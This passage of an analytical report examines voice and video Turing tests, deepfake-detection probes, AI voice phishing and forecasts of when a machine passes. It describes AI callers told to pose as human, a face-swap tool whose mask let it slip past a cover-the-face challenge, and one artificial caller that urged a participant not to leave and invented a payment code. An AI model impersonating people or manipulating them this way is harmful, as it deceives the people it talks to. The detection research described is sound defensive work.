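The ranking of the systems is unreliable. Each system had only nine dialogues per language, which received about 60 verdicts on average. With 60 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi's 31% would run from about 21% to 43%. The true uncertainty is greater because verdicts on the same few dialogues are not independent. The gap between the systems and the people is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

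Li and colleagues treat 50% as the score a machine needs to pass. That is the wrong comparison in a test with one candidate, because a system that scored 55% would still be easy to tell from people who scored 87%. The signal-detection model used above for Rahimov and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how the systems would do in a three-party test. Overall, listeners called people human 70% of the time and speech-to-speech systems 16%. If *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, then

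*d* = *z*(0.70) − *z*(0.16) ≈ 1.5

P(correct with two candidates) = Φ(1.5/√2) ≈ 0.86

Judges who could compare an average system with a person would therefore correctly identify it as the machine about 86% of the time. Its win rate would be about 14%, compared with 73% for GPT-4.5 in typed conversation.

Listeners who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, and those who knew it least 64.2%. This difference may overstate the advantage of informed judges, because some of it could come from experienced listeners being more suspicious in general. Two thirds of the dialogues had a machine as the second speaker, so someone who answered "machine" every time would have scored 67%, slightly more than the least familiar group. Experienced listeners may also have recognised the stock voice of an assistant they use every day, which would not help against a machine with an unfamiliar voice.

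### What gave the systems away

To find out why the systems failed, the researchers had people rate the second speaker on 18 features, from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like). The features fall into five groups:

| Group | Features | What sounds machine-like |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and habits of speech | Memory, logic, correct pronunciation, switching between languages, vagueness, fillers, implied meaning | Forgetting what someone said, or always being precise and literal |
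| Delivery | Rhythm, intonation, stress, sounds such as laughter | Regular pauses, flat pitch, emphasis on the wrong word |
| Traces of the body | Breath and mouth noises, unsteady pronunciation, accent | Speech that is too clean and too clear |
| Persona | Flattery, written style | Constant agreement, thanks and apologies; lists |
| Emotion | Emotion in the words, emotion in the voice | A tone that doesn't match the words |

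The systems scored close to people on memory, logic and pronunciation. They did badly on rhythm, intonation and stress, seldom used fillers or vague expressions, and made few breathing sounds. They expressed emotion less convincingly than people did, especially in their voices. They also sounded like assistants. For example, a system might respond to someone's plans for five days in Korea with exaggerated praise.

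Li and colleagues conclude that understanding is no longer the main obstacle. This is plausible for conversations of under a minute, which contain little to remember or contradict. A two-hour interview would test memory and logic far more, and the ratings can't show how these systems would perform in one.

Another weakness of the ratings is that three experts later reviewed them knowing which speakers were machines. The 36 original raters did not know this. The experts changed 29% of the ratings, typically by about two points on the five-point scale. An expert who knows that a speaker is a machine may well find its intonation more mechanical, so the review could have created some of the contrast between people and machines.

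The pseudo-human dialogues provide better evidence that delivery matters, because many of them used lightly edited human conversations. Listeners still judged the second speaker human in only 26% to 38% of verdicts, so a humanlike script was not enough to make a synthetic voice pass as human. Most of the speech-to-speech systems did worse, which suggests problems beyond voice quality. Li and colleagues did not test the opposite combination, with human actors speaking the systems' words. If listeners also judged the actors to be machines, that would show that the words were at fault.

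### AI listeners

Nine ready-made AI models also judged the recordings. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, less than it would have scored by answering "machine" every time. OpenAI's audio version of GPT-4o correctly identified 96% of the people but only 27% of the speech-to-speech systems and fewer than 1% of the pseudo-humans, because it usually answered "human". The chatbots in the Paris text study had the same bias. SeaLLMs-Audio had the opposite bias and correctly identified only 11% of the people.

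A judge that Li and colleagues trained did far better. It first estimates the 18 ratings from the audio, then weighs them to reach a verdict. It was right 96% of the time, and 93% of the time on pseudo-human dialogues, which were absent from its training data. The recordings therefore contained consistent signs of a machine that many listeners missed.

### Whom the design helped

Most of Li and colleagues' choices made the machines harder to detect. They evened out the pauses in the dialogues, which hid slow replies. They dropped many human dialogues with interruptions because the systems could not yet interrupt like people, so the human dialogues that listeners heard had fewer interruptions than ordinary conversation. They also discarded conversations in which a system revealed that it was an AI, answered in the wrong language or became aggressive. In a live test, the machine would probably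 have failed in all of those conversations.

The speakers in the studio also made the test easier for the machine. They knew they were talking to one and had instructions to keep the conversation natural, so nobody asked a trick question. Listeners judged one candidate at a time, from dialogues of about 20 to 60 seconds. Accuracy didn't vary significantly with length, but that range is too narrow to show how accurate listeners would be after an hour.

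Other design choices helped the judges. The instructions to the systems were brief and mostly described the situation, whereas the persona that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in text tests specified a personality and a writing style. The systems used the voices of commercial assistants. Some of the human dialogues came from existing collections, so differences in recording quality could have been a clue.

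On balance, the evidence that these systems fail with these prompts is convincing. A live judge would have heard everything the listeners heard and could have asked more questions. In Rathi and colleagues' text experiment, live judges were right 16 percentage points more often than people who read the same conversations afterwards. Better prompts might have narrowed the gap between the systems and humans, but they would have had to improve how the systems sounded as well as what they said.

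### Systems that listen while they speak

The main technical change since then is the full-duplex system, which listens and speaks at the same time. *One model talks, another one thinks* traces the approach from Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, to Nvidia's PersonaPlex in January 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Live in July 2026. A model from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab processes sound, video and text in parallel, in 200-millisecond pieces, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model*.

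GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks and stay quiet while the user thinks. It passes hard questions to a larger model in the background and keeps the conversation going until the answer arrives. This deals with the long silence after a difficult question, which is one of the worst problems for a machine on a live call.

OpenAI says people strongly preferred GPT-Live to its previous voice mode after talking to each for five to ten minutes. These were real conversations, much longer than Li and colleagues' recordings, but OpenAI reported no comparison with human speakers.

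Other evaluations of full-duplex systems also don't test whether listeners can tell the machine from a person. The raters in *DiffuPlex* (2026) knew which speaker was the assistant and judged how well it gave way when the user interrupted. In *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, Soltani and Boulianne (2026) applied common measures of pauses, turn-taking, backchannels and interruptions to conversations between people as well as to machines. They found a trade-off between scoring well on the measures and talking naturally. A system could therefore get the highest score on such a benchmark and still sound unnatural to a judge.

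The nearest thing to a test of newer systems against people comes from research on phone scams. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls by people and by six voice systems, including a full-duplex version of Meta's Llama. Participants gave some systems, most notably one from the company Sesame, ratings comparable to those of human callers or slightly higher. The researchers' summary of the study, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, adds that participants struggled to tell the AI voices from the human ones.

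This suggests that the gap in recorded speech has narrowed, at least for short calls with a fixed purpose. But a scammer controls the conversation, and the participants could not reply. The rates at which people fell for the scams are also poor evidence of a pass, because the caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance, regardless of whether participants thought the caller was a human or an AI.

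Nobody is known to have repeated Li and colleagues' test with full-duplex systems. Better timing alone would probably not change the result much, because the researchers had already edited most of the timing problems out of the recordings. To do well in that test, full-duplex systems would need more natural intonation and emotion, and would have to sound less like assistants. Their timing would matter much more in a live test.

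As of October 2026, there was no known report of a live voice test in which judges questioned both a machine and a person, although one may have been missed. Metaculus's two-hour test would not qualify, since it requires only audio files. A live voice test could follow Jones and Bergen's three-party design, with two calls over identical lines.

Such a test could also isolate what gives a machine away. Researchers could add the same one-second delay to both lines, to remove any disadvantage from the machine's slow replies, and compare its win rate with and without the delay. In other games they could run the foil's speech through a voice converter, so that both candidates sounded synthetic and the judges had to rely on the candidates' words and timing. If the machine won only in those games, its own voice would still be giving it away in the others.

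## Video tests

A video call lets the judge watch the candidate's face as well as hear a voice, and show things to the candidate. As of October 2026, there was no known report of an adversarial video test with human foils, although one may have been missed. The nearest evidence comes from *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), which describes 200 recorded calls in which artificial callers posed as people. Most participants said afterwards that they had realised within ten seconds that the caller was artificial.

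### What a live call demands

The machine has to hear the judge, produce a reply, speak it and generate a matching face before the silence becomes suspicious. English speakers usually leave about a quarter of a second between turns. *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026) reports a delay of 0.55 seconds for its system's full audio-visual response, which a judge might take for ordinary hesitation. Many published figures cover only part of the process. For the LiveTalk system, *Wan-Streamer v0.1* lists 0.33 seconds to the first frame of video, while *Runway Characters* (2026) lists 1.16 seconds per turn. A judge would notice the longer delay, especially after a hard question.

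In a video test, the avatar's lips have to match its words, and the rest of its face has to move plausibly while the judge is talking. *AVTR-1* (2026) describes an open system that generates frames continuously, even when the avatar isn't speaking. The avatar's movements are driven by its own audio when it speaks and by the other person's audio when it listens. An avatar animated this way could nod at the right points in a story, but it would not react to a judge who silently grimaced or put on a false moustache.

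Timing also affects whether people think they are dealing with someone live. In *Implying social interaction and its influence on gaze behavior to the eyes*, participants explained why they thought a person on a screen was live or pre-recorded. Fourteen answers mentioned well-timed behaviour, and 13 of those were reasons for thinking the person was live.

To react to what the judge shows, the machine needs a model that can interpret the judge's video. Current models are good at naming objects, so asking the candidate to name one might reveal less than testing what it notices without being asked. For example, the judge could hold a book upside down while talking about something else, and see whether the candidate mentions it.

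The picture also has to stay consistent. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video research, lists identity, clothing and background among the things that must not change over a long video. *InteractiveAvatar* (2026) adds a visual memory to an avatar, partly because earlier systems could not keep track of long-term context. A judge could test this by asking the candidate to put a pen on a shelf, leave the frame and come back, then asking for the pen an hour later.

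*DF-Captcha* (Mirsky, 2022) proposes a "deepfake Turing test" for suspicious callers and gives the most detailed list of physical probes. A caller might have to turn around, press on their nose, fold an ear, drop an object or spill some water. These tasks are easy for a person, but a system built to animate faces may have seen few examples of them in training and would also have to simulate how skin, cloth or water moves. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) describes a live fake that ran at 35 frames per second with negligible distortion as long as the face stayed toward the camera.

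In one test that doesn't need the candidate's cooperation, the judge's computer displays a pattern on the candidate's screen and checks for its reflection in the candidate's eyes. According to *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022), none of the real-time deepfakes tested could reproduce the reflection, though newer systems might.

The other probes work only if candidates have to comply. A machine could claim a stiff neck or a bad connection, as Eugene Goostman's character excused gaps in his knowledge. Human foils may also have good reasons to refuse, such as not wanting to spill water next to a laptop. The rules would therefore have to set a minimum picture quality and specify in advance which requests a candidate can decline.

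### Disguised people and artificial callers

Most research on live video fakes concerns face swaps, in which software replaces a real person's face during a call. The person still understands the questions, chooses the answers and moves their own hands. A successful face swap shows that a generated face can look real, but it doesn't show whether a machine can also hold a conversation, as a fully artificial caller must.

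| | Human chooses the words | Machine chooses the words |
|---|---|---|
| Real face | Ordinary human foil | Actor repeating a language model's replies |
| Generated face | Disguised human | Fully artificial caller |

A probe can be easy for one kind of fake and hard for the other. If a judge asks to see a cup, a disguised human only has to pick one up in front of the camera, while an artificial caller has to generate the cup, the hand and the way the fingers close around the handle.

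*GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022) tested eight challenges designed to make face swaps visibly worse. Human evaluators achieved an AUC of 88.6%, and an automatic system achieved 80.1%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video, rather than the percentage of correct verdicts, and guessing would give 50%. The evaluators watched recordings, so they could not choose their own challenges, and the face swaps were made with 2022 software.

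More recent software can handle some of the challenges. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) ran 108 live sessions with six people. The participants appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used one of two face-swap tools in the other 72. In each session, they held still for two seconds and then performed several random actions, such as turning their head or covering their mouth. A detection program scored the video instead of a human judge. Its AUC was 0.878 when people held still and 0.988 when it averaged over all the actions.

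However, covering part of the face did not help against one of the tools, FaceFusion. The detector's AUC fell from 0.910 when people held still to 0.840 when they covered part of their face. FaceFusion used a mask that left objects in front of the face untouched, so the viewer saw a real hand. Firc and colleagues did not run the tool without the mask, so they cannot be sure it was the cause. Still, the result suggests that a judge using a list of tricks from 2022 might see a hand pass cleanly over a fake face and wrongly conclude that the face is real.

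The fakes also typically took about a second longer to complete the actions. Some of this delay came from the software and the virtual camera, so another setup could be faster. The full detection system, which also required people to complete every action in time, wrongly rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. A foil in a video test could likewise fail by being slow or badly lit.

No known experiment has measured how often people on a live call notice a face swap when they are looking for one. People who have no reason to look for a swap can miss it. In *Using deepfakes for experiments in the social sciences*, students watched a recorded lecture in which software had replaced the lecturer's face. When the researchers asked what the study was about, nobody suggested that the video was fake. In *Where extended reality and AI may take us*, two people in a shared virtual-reality event swapped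 bodies, and many of the others present did not notice, even though the voices had changed. Both studies provide little evidence about how well a judge would do if their only task were to find the fake.

### Two hundred calls with artificial people

Barrington and colleagues tested fully artificial callers. They combined faces from the companies HeyGen and Tavus with synthetic voices and language models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini. They instructed each system to act human, never mention AI and lead the conversation. The 200 participants, recruited online, did not know they would be talking to a machine. They spent at least ten minutes chatting, planning a party, making up a story or being interviewed for a teaching job.

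Afterwards the researchers revealed that the caller was an AI and asked participants how long they had taken to realise this:

| Time to realise | Participants |
|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 80.5% |
| 10 to 30 seconds | 13.0% |
| 30 seconds to 2 minutes | 2.5% |
| Over 5 minutes | 3.0% |
| Did not realise | 1.0% |

These times are probably too short, because participants already knew the answer and some may not have wanted to admit that a machine had fooled them. One person who chose "over 5 minutes" also wrote that the mouth and face had given it away from the beginning. There were no human callers for comparison, so it is unclear how many participants would have said the same about a real person with a poor webcam.

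The result still matters, but nobody had asked the participants to look for a machine, and the machine controlled the conversation, so a judge who was trying to expose it should do better. The most common clues were unnatural movement (18% of responses), the voice (16%), facial expressions (11%) and a face that looked too perfect (11%).

Only 7% of responses mentioned delay, although the machines took an average of 3.79 seconds to reply, about 15 times the usual gap between speakers. Perhaps most people had already decided based on the face. Faster replies alone would probably not have been enough for these systems to pass.

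Participants most often rated the picture, voice and conversation "quite realistic", with the picture getting the most low ratings. Yet nearly everyone said they had recognised the machine. Realism ratings are therefore a poor substitute for asking participants whether the person they saw was real, although a developer could quote them as a success.

Some machines also made mistakes that an informed judge would quickly recognise. Many could not hang up and kept saying goodbye. One suddenly switched to Spanish and one to German. In another call, the machine told the participant not to leave and invented a code for claiming payment.

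### Avatar V's recorded test

Generated faces are harder to spot when judges cannot talk to them. *Avatar V* (HeyGen Research, 2026) describes a system that learns a person's appearance and mannerisms from a video and then generates new footage of them. Three trained annotators each saw 18 pairs of clips, one real and one generated, and tried to pick the real one. They were right in 42 of 54 judgements (77.8%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

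Avatar V's developers call their benchmark an "Avatar Turing Test", but it involves no conversation. The system received the first frame and soundtrack of the real recording, so it had to generate convincing movement but not a voice or words. Video experiments like this are commonly called Turing tests. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), participants in a "Visual Turing Test" watch a clip twice and say whether it is real.

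HeyGen Research also reports that at least one annotator picked the generated clip in 61.1% of cases (11 of 18). This figure counts a pair as a success for the machine even if the other two annotators were right. The chance that a given annotator was wrong was only 22.2%.

It also depends on the number of annotators. If each one independently has a 22.2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of *n* annotators is wrong is

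P(at least one wrong) = 1 − 0.778^*n*

This gives 53% for three annotators and 92% for ten, although the video is equally convincing in both cases. A perfect imitation would leave all three annotators guessing, which would give 87.5%, so 61.1% is also well short of that.

The 12 wrong judgements were spread over 11 pairs, so ten pairs fooled one annotator each and one pair fooled two. A majority vote would therefore have picked the real clip in 17 of the 18 pairs.

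With so few judgements, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 87%, and the real uncertainty is greater because only three people made them all. The developers also ran the test themselves. The result is still reasonable evidence that generated clips can sometimes fool a trained viewer.

Avatar V scored 8.97 on a standard automatic measure of how well lips match speech, compared with 7.93 for the real recordings. This higher score does not show that Avatar V looks like a real person.

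### Reactions without words

*React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposes a live test without speech. A judge interacts with an on-screen character or robot for one minute, using only movement, gestures and facial expressions. The judge then says whether the character is autonomous or remotely controlled by a person. An autonomous character passes if most judges think a person is controlling it.

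This removes the need to generate a convincing human. The character looks the same whether a person or a program controls it, so the judge can only go by how it behaves. Turing's teleprinter served much the same purpose.

The researchers tried the format with 20 adults and six cartoon-like characters, including a human, a robot, a penguin and a banana. They told participants that all six were autonomous, but a person controlled every one. The trial therefore shows how people test a character but not how well a machine would do.

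Participants initiated 1,111 interactions in 120 minutes, or about nine a minute. They bent down to see whether the character would copy them, pretended to poke or punch it, and tried to peel the banana. Some used several gestures in a row, such as pointing at themselves, making a heart and pointing at the character. A machine would have to remember the earlier gestures to understand the last one.

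Only eight of the 20 participants suspected that a person was controlling any of the characters. The human character drew the most suspicion, with four votes, and nobody suspected the banana. A real person would have missed the proposed pass mark with every character, probably largely because participants had been told that no people were involved. But as in other two-party tests, a machine's score would mean little without human-controlled characters for comparison.

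Network delays also caused problems. Some participants took quick reactions as a sign of a human operator, while one thought they made a program more likely. Another thought the reaction times were too uniform to be human. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing network delays and comparing only characters that look similar.

### The Total Turing Test

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a much broader standard, the Total Turing Test. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the candidate must be able to use language and do everything a person can do in the physical world. It must therefore be a robot, since a program with no body could not lift a chair or catch a ball.

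In a video call, the judge can check whether the candidate sees and hears, whether its expressions fit the conversation, and whether it can follow instructions that involve its body and surroundings. The judge cannot test touch, smell or most kinds of movement. For example, the judge cannot shake the candidate's hand, pass it a heavy box or walk around behind it.

A more fundamental limitation of video tests is that a machine on a call only has to produce a picture of an action. A video model that generates a convincing image of someone pouring water demonstrates knowledge of what pouring looks like, but it has not poured anything. A robot in front of a real camera could pour the water and still fail because its face doesn't look human.

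Organisers could include a physical task by sending both candidates the same sealed box. At the judge's request, each would open it on camera and assemble whatever was inside. A program with no body would need help to see what was in the box, so the rules would have to specify whether a human assistant was allowed.

### A possible test

The parts of an adversarial video test already exist. Rahimov and colleagues suggest adding audio and video to the Turing test, and organisers could adapt their enhanced text test, including its shared bonus, to two live calls. Both calls would need the same resolution, compression and framing, since differences in video quality could otherwise affect the judge's verdict.

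Judges could ask for anything the agreed rules allow. They would also make a few requests assigned at random, such as turning sideways or handling an object, so that researchers could learn which ones work. The foil could help by offering to do something difficult, such as carrying the laptop to a window and describing the street. Provisional verdicts after ten seconds, one minute and ten minutes would show when judges became suspicious without relying on their memories.

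An avatar like those in the 200 calls would make a good control and would help show whether the video quality was good enough for a useful test.

The organisers could then vary the face and the words separately. In some games the foil would also have a face generated by the machine's avatar software. In others an actor would repeat the language model's replies as they came through an earpiece. If judges caught the machine only when its face was generated and the foil's was real, they would be recognising it by its face. If they also caught it when an actor spoke for it, they would be recognising it by its words too, or possibly by the actor's delay in repeating each line.

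A first test can be small. If judges are right 80% of the time, about 20 games are enough for an 80% chance of showing that they beat guessing, according to the formula used for the text tests.

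## What forecasting platforms and prediction markets imply

Nobody is known to have held any of the long tests, so every date for a pass is a forecast. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the long, informed, adversarial test was May 2029. On Manifold, the expected year for a similar test has ranged from 2031 to 2046. Much of this spread comes from differences in how the two sites calculate their figures and from traders' doubts that anyone will hold a test.

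### How forecasts and trades produce a number

Forecasters answer a "when" question on Metaculus by spreading 100% probability over the possible dates. The site combines their forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and shows the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. It also shows the two dates that enclose the middle half of the probability, leaving a 25% chance that the event comes before the earlier date and a 25% chance that it comes after the later one.

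A prediction market gets its probability from trades. On a real-money market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price closer to $1 implies a higher probability, according to Fortune. A trader who sees a contract at 40 cents and thinks the event has a 60% chance expects to gain 20 cents on each one. Buying pushes the price up, and the trader can keep buying until it reaches 60 cents or the money runs out. Manifold works in a similar way with mana, a play currency that users can't exchange for cash.

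Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. This is little reassurance about forecasts for a test that may be decades away, because a platform can only check its forecasts on questions that have already resolved.

### The long, informed, adversarial test

In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for Barnett's test was 4 December 2028. It had moved to 11 April 2029 by September and to 10 May 2029 by October, while the number of forecasters rose only from 171 to 175. The middle half of the October forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033, a range of nearly seven years.

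The slip of five months does not have to mean that forecasters lost confidence. When a month goes by without a pass, the probability they had given to that month has to move to later dates. If a forecast gave a probability *q* to a period that then passes without the event, and nothing else changes, the new median is the date at which the old forecast reached

0.5 + *q*/2

Suppose the February forecast had put a 6% probability on the eight months before October. The new median would then be the date at which the old forecast reached 53%, about five months after the old median. The passage of time could therefore explain the whole slip.

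The latest known figure is now a year old, too old to quote as a current forecast. By the same formula, it gave almost a quarter of the probability to dates before October 2026, and there is still no known report of a pass. Removing that quarter would move the median to around 2031, when the old forecast reached about 62%. But forecasters may also have learned something since then that makes an early pass more likely. Metaculus's medians for two related questions on general AI moved earlier during 2026, so the current median for the long test could be earlier or later than May 2029.

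### Manifold's expected year

Manifold's market *AGI When?* has about 1,100 traders and resolves to the year in which a machine exists that could pass a high-quality adversarial test. Traders seem to be rapidly losing confidence that such a machine will exist soon. In archived copies of the market, the expected year was 2032 in December 2025, 2036 or 2038 in March 2026, and 2046 in May 2026.

But a page can be much older than the date on which an archive saved it. Manifold's "December 2025" page shows total trading of 650,000 mana, less than the 970,000 that the market had reached by April 2025, and its traders are still wondering how good GPT-5 will be. It probably dates from late 2024. Manifold's "May 2026" page lacks several comments that appear in the copies saved in March, so its 2046 is probably older than their figures. The likely order is:

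| Probable date | Expected year | Total traded (mana) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 2032 | 650,000 |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 970,000 |
| May 2025 | 2034 | 980,000 |
| Between May 2025 and early 2026 | 2046 | 1.1 million |
| Early 2026 | 2036 and 2038 | 1.1 million |

In this order, the expected year swings widely and then partly recovers. It is also a mean rather than a median. The market has a separate answer for each year, and Manifold multiplies each year by its probability and adds up the results. A trader pointed out in the comments that the answers for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62% while the expected year was 2031. The median was then 2029 or earlier, close to Metaculus's.

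The last answer has a large effect on the mean. Because it covers 2049 and every later year, it also attracts traders who think the test will never happen. Moving 10 points of probability from 2029 to 2049 raises the mean by two years (0.1 × 20), as much as the difference between the two copies saved in March 2026. A mean of 2046 is possible only if traders put no more than about a third of the probability on years before 2040. It is hard to believe that so many people changed their minds after the spring of 2025, when they put 62% on the years up to 2029.

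A few large trades are a more likely explanation. Between April and May 2025 the expected year jumped from 2031 to 2034, although total trading rose by only about 10,000 mana, or 1%. Ten new users could trade that much with the 1,000 mana each gets for joining. In late 2024 a trader complained in the comments that the market had no limit orders (standing offers to buy or sell at a set price), and that people had to sell their shares one year at a time and pay extra fees. A single player could therefore move the expected year a long way if nobody was ready to trade against them. At one point shares in 2043 cost three times as much as those in 2042 or 2044, and 2043 jumped to 13% while the trader was writing the comment.

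Some traders also expected a late date for reasons unrelated to machines' capabilities. In early 2026, one sold shares and explained in Manifold's comments that someone would first have to bother to hold the test and build a frontier model that would deceive people, which they expected to delay the answer by years. Another trader had argued earlier that a well-behaved general AI would be easy to spot because developers train their models to be polite and truthful. Someone replied that a general AI could pass by definition.

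The market's wording supports the reply, because the machine only has to be capable of passing. A model might refuse to impersonate a human as a developer's public chatbot but do it very well with different instructions. However, Manifold doesn't explain how anyone would establish that capability without a test, and it says the criteria are still in draft. Traders therefore have reason to worry about the resolution, and the expected year partly reflects what they think Manifold's staff will accept.

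Tying up play money for years probably does not explain the late dates. A share in 2049 ties up a trader's mana for 23 years, compared with two for a share in 2028. If traders wanted a return of 5% a year, they would pay about a third as much for a share in 2049 as for one in 2028, even if they thought both years equally likely. That would make the late answers too cheap and the expected year too early.

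### Capability, test and acceptance

Most of these questions resolve on an event, so the forecaster has to consider whether a machine could pass, whether anyone will hold a suitable test, and whether the people in charge of the question will accept the result. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80% chance that a machine could pass by a certain date. If it could, there is a 60% chance that someone holds a qualifying test in time, and then a 90% chance that the result is accepted. The chance that the question resolves positively is

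0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432

or about 43%. Someone who took this as the chance that a machine could pass would think it less likely than not, although the forecaster thinks it very likely. Even complete certainty that a machine could pass would raise the forecast only to 54%.

A reader can't infer the chance of a capable machine from a forecast without knowing how likely the forecaster thinks the test is to take place. A forecast of 43% is consistent with an 80% chance of a capable machine if the test has a 60% chance of taking place, and with a 96% chance of a capable machine if the test has a 50% chance of taking place.

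Forecast dates shift for the same reason. If a machine could already pass, and each year there were a 30% chance that someone would hold a qualifying test and publish the result, the chance of a published pass within two years would be 1 − 0.7² = 51%. The median date would therefore be about two years away, even though the machine needed no improvement. The long tests may well be delayed in this way, because they are expensive to run and no laboratory needs one to sell its products.

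Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, avoided the problem by asking when someone develops a system capable of passing, whether or not anyone tests it. As a result, nobody can settle the question by pointing to an event. In its modified test, the machine competes against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts, and at least half of the judges must rate it more human than at least a third of the foils. With five foils, it has to beat two of them instead of Metaculus's one. Samotsvety conceded that judges might still be able to tell a general AI from a human long after it had become very capable and economically valuable.

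Whether passing a Turing test resolves a market can also depend on someone who did not write the question. In a comment on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a moderator considers two ways to resolve several AGI markets whose creators no longer manage them. One is a very demanding Turing test, with AI experts as judges and people with science doctorates as foils. The other is an AI that can do a remote worker's job. The moderator thinks the two are not very different, since hours of questioning by an expert would test many of the same abilities. But many traders seem to have bet against AGI because they thought the original creator would not accept any Turing test. They agreed only that passing a long, informed, adversarial test was necessary, so a machine could pass one without settling these markets.

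### The Kurzweil-Kapor bet

The bet makes it easier to compare platforms because the Long Now Foundation will announce one winner and the rules anticipate a session in 2029, but the platforms' forecasts still differ. In October 2025, the 525 forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question collectively gave an 85% chance of a pass. On Manifold, a market on the same bet was at 58% in April 2025, and a second market was at 60% in July. By November the first had fallen to 52%, according to the related questions listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

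A positive result requires a capable machine, a completed test and an accepted result. Metaculus's 85% forecast therefore implies that each of these has a chance of at least 85%, given the ones before it. If the three chances were equal, each would be about 95%.

A forecast of 85% looks high, since even a perfect imitator would win a majority of the bet's three trials only 59% of the time. These forecasters must therefore expect something that improves the odds, such as a committee that accepts a single successful trial or judges who find the machine more convincing than real people. Kurzweil could also get a second session, which would give a perfect imitator about an 83% chance of winning at least one session under the majority rule. Kapor might concede, or many forecasters may not have worked through the rules.

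Metaculus's own forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. The October 2025 forecast for the long, informed, adversarial test implies a chance of about 55% that a machine passes before 2030, which is 30 points lower than the forecast for the bet. The bet's figure should be higher because it has an organiser and doesn't need expert judges, but its pass mark is also stricter. Only 175 people forecast the long test, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

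As of October 2026 there was no known real-money market on the bet, though one may exist. Prices in such a market would be hard to interpret because a buyer in late 2026 would wait more than three years for a payout. At 4% annual interest, a contract with a 60% chance of paying $1 would be worth about 53 cents, unless the platform paid interest on the stake.

### Questions that rely on the Loebner Prize

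Metaculus's question on the first "weakly general" AI requires a single system to meet four conditions. It must reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, score well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American school exam), and explore all 24 rooms of an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play.

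*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the silver medal is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. This is plausible, since a developer can train a system on common-sense problems, mathematics and a video game without these changing in response, while a judge can look for whatever the developer missed.

The Loebner Prize held its last contest in 2019 and never awarded a silver medal, so whoever resolves the question has to decide what would have won one. Accounts of the old rules differ on how many judges a program had to convince. GPT-5 won 59% of its 15-minute games in Jones and Bergen's study. If it did equally well in the 27-minute rounds that Loebner planned for 2006, it would have about an 81% chance of convincing at least two of four judges and about a 46% chance of convincing at least three.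 Metaculus forecasters could therefore reasonably expect GPT-5 to win the medal if two judges were enough and to miss it if three were needed. It is also unclear whether an 81% chance would satisfy the word "reliably" in the question.

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened in September 2021, two years after the last contest. Its five forecasters gave a median of July 2031 and, strangely, a 10% chance that the medal would come before 20 October 2021. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on 27 October 2021, more than three years before it was due to close, presumably because the prize had ended.

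A far more popular Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had a similar problem. Its 791 forecasters gave a 60% chance of a pass, but no contest was left to award the medal, so a positive answer would require someone to choose another test that was similar enough. In December 2024 the question was closed, but Metaculus had not yet resolved it.

### From the silver test to general AI

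The question on the first general AI system replaces the silver medal with the two-hour test and adds its own harder conditions. Forecasters expect it to resolve several years later:

| Copy of Metaculus | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| July 2026 or later | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

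The earliest forecast dates come from a copy of Metaculus whose exact date is uncertain. It has more comments than the June copy, so it is later than June. If it is the newest of the three copies, forecasters moved their dates about a year earlier for weakly general AI and about two years earlier for general AI after the July copy with the later dates.

The weakly general question shows how far such medians can move. According to The Decoder, the question's median was 2050 in early 2020 and later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. The question was still open in summer 2026. This single miss does not show that the forecasters were badly wrong, because they had given half of the probability to later dates. But a median that can move 16 years in one year is a poor guide to the exact date.

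A separate Metaculus question covers the number of years between the silver test and AGI. In October 2025, the median forecast was 1.3 years, with an interquartile range of 1.06 to 2.53 years. This seems to conflict with the gaps of three to five years in the table. A weakly general system must be able to pass a silver-type test, so the gap between the silver test and general AI should be at least as long as the gap between weakly general AI and general AI.

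The figures can still be consistent, because the median gap is not the same as the gap between two medians. Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

| | Silver test | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Future B | 2028 | 2033 | 5 years |
| Future C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |

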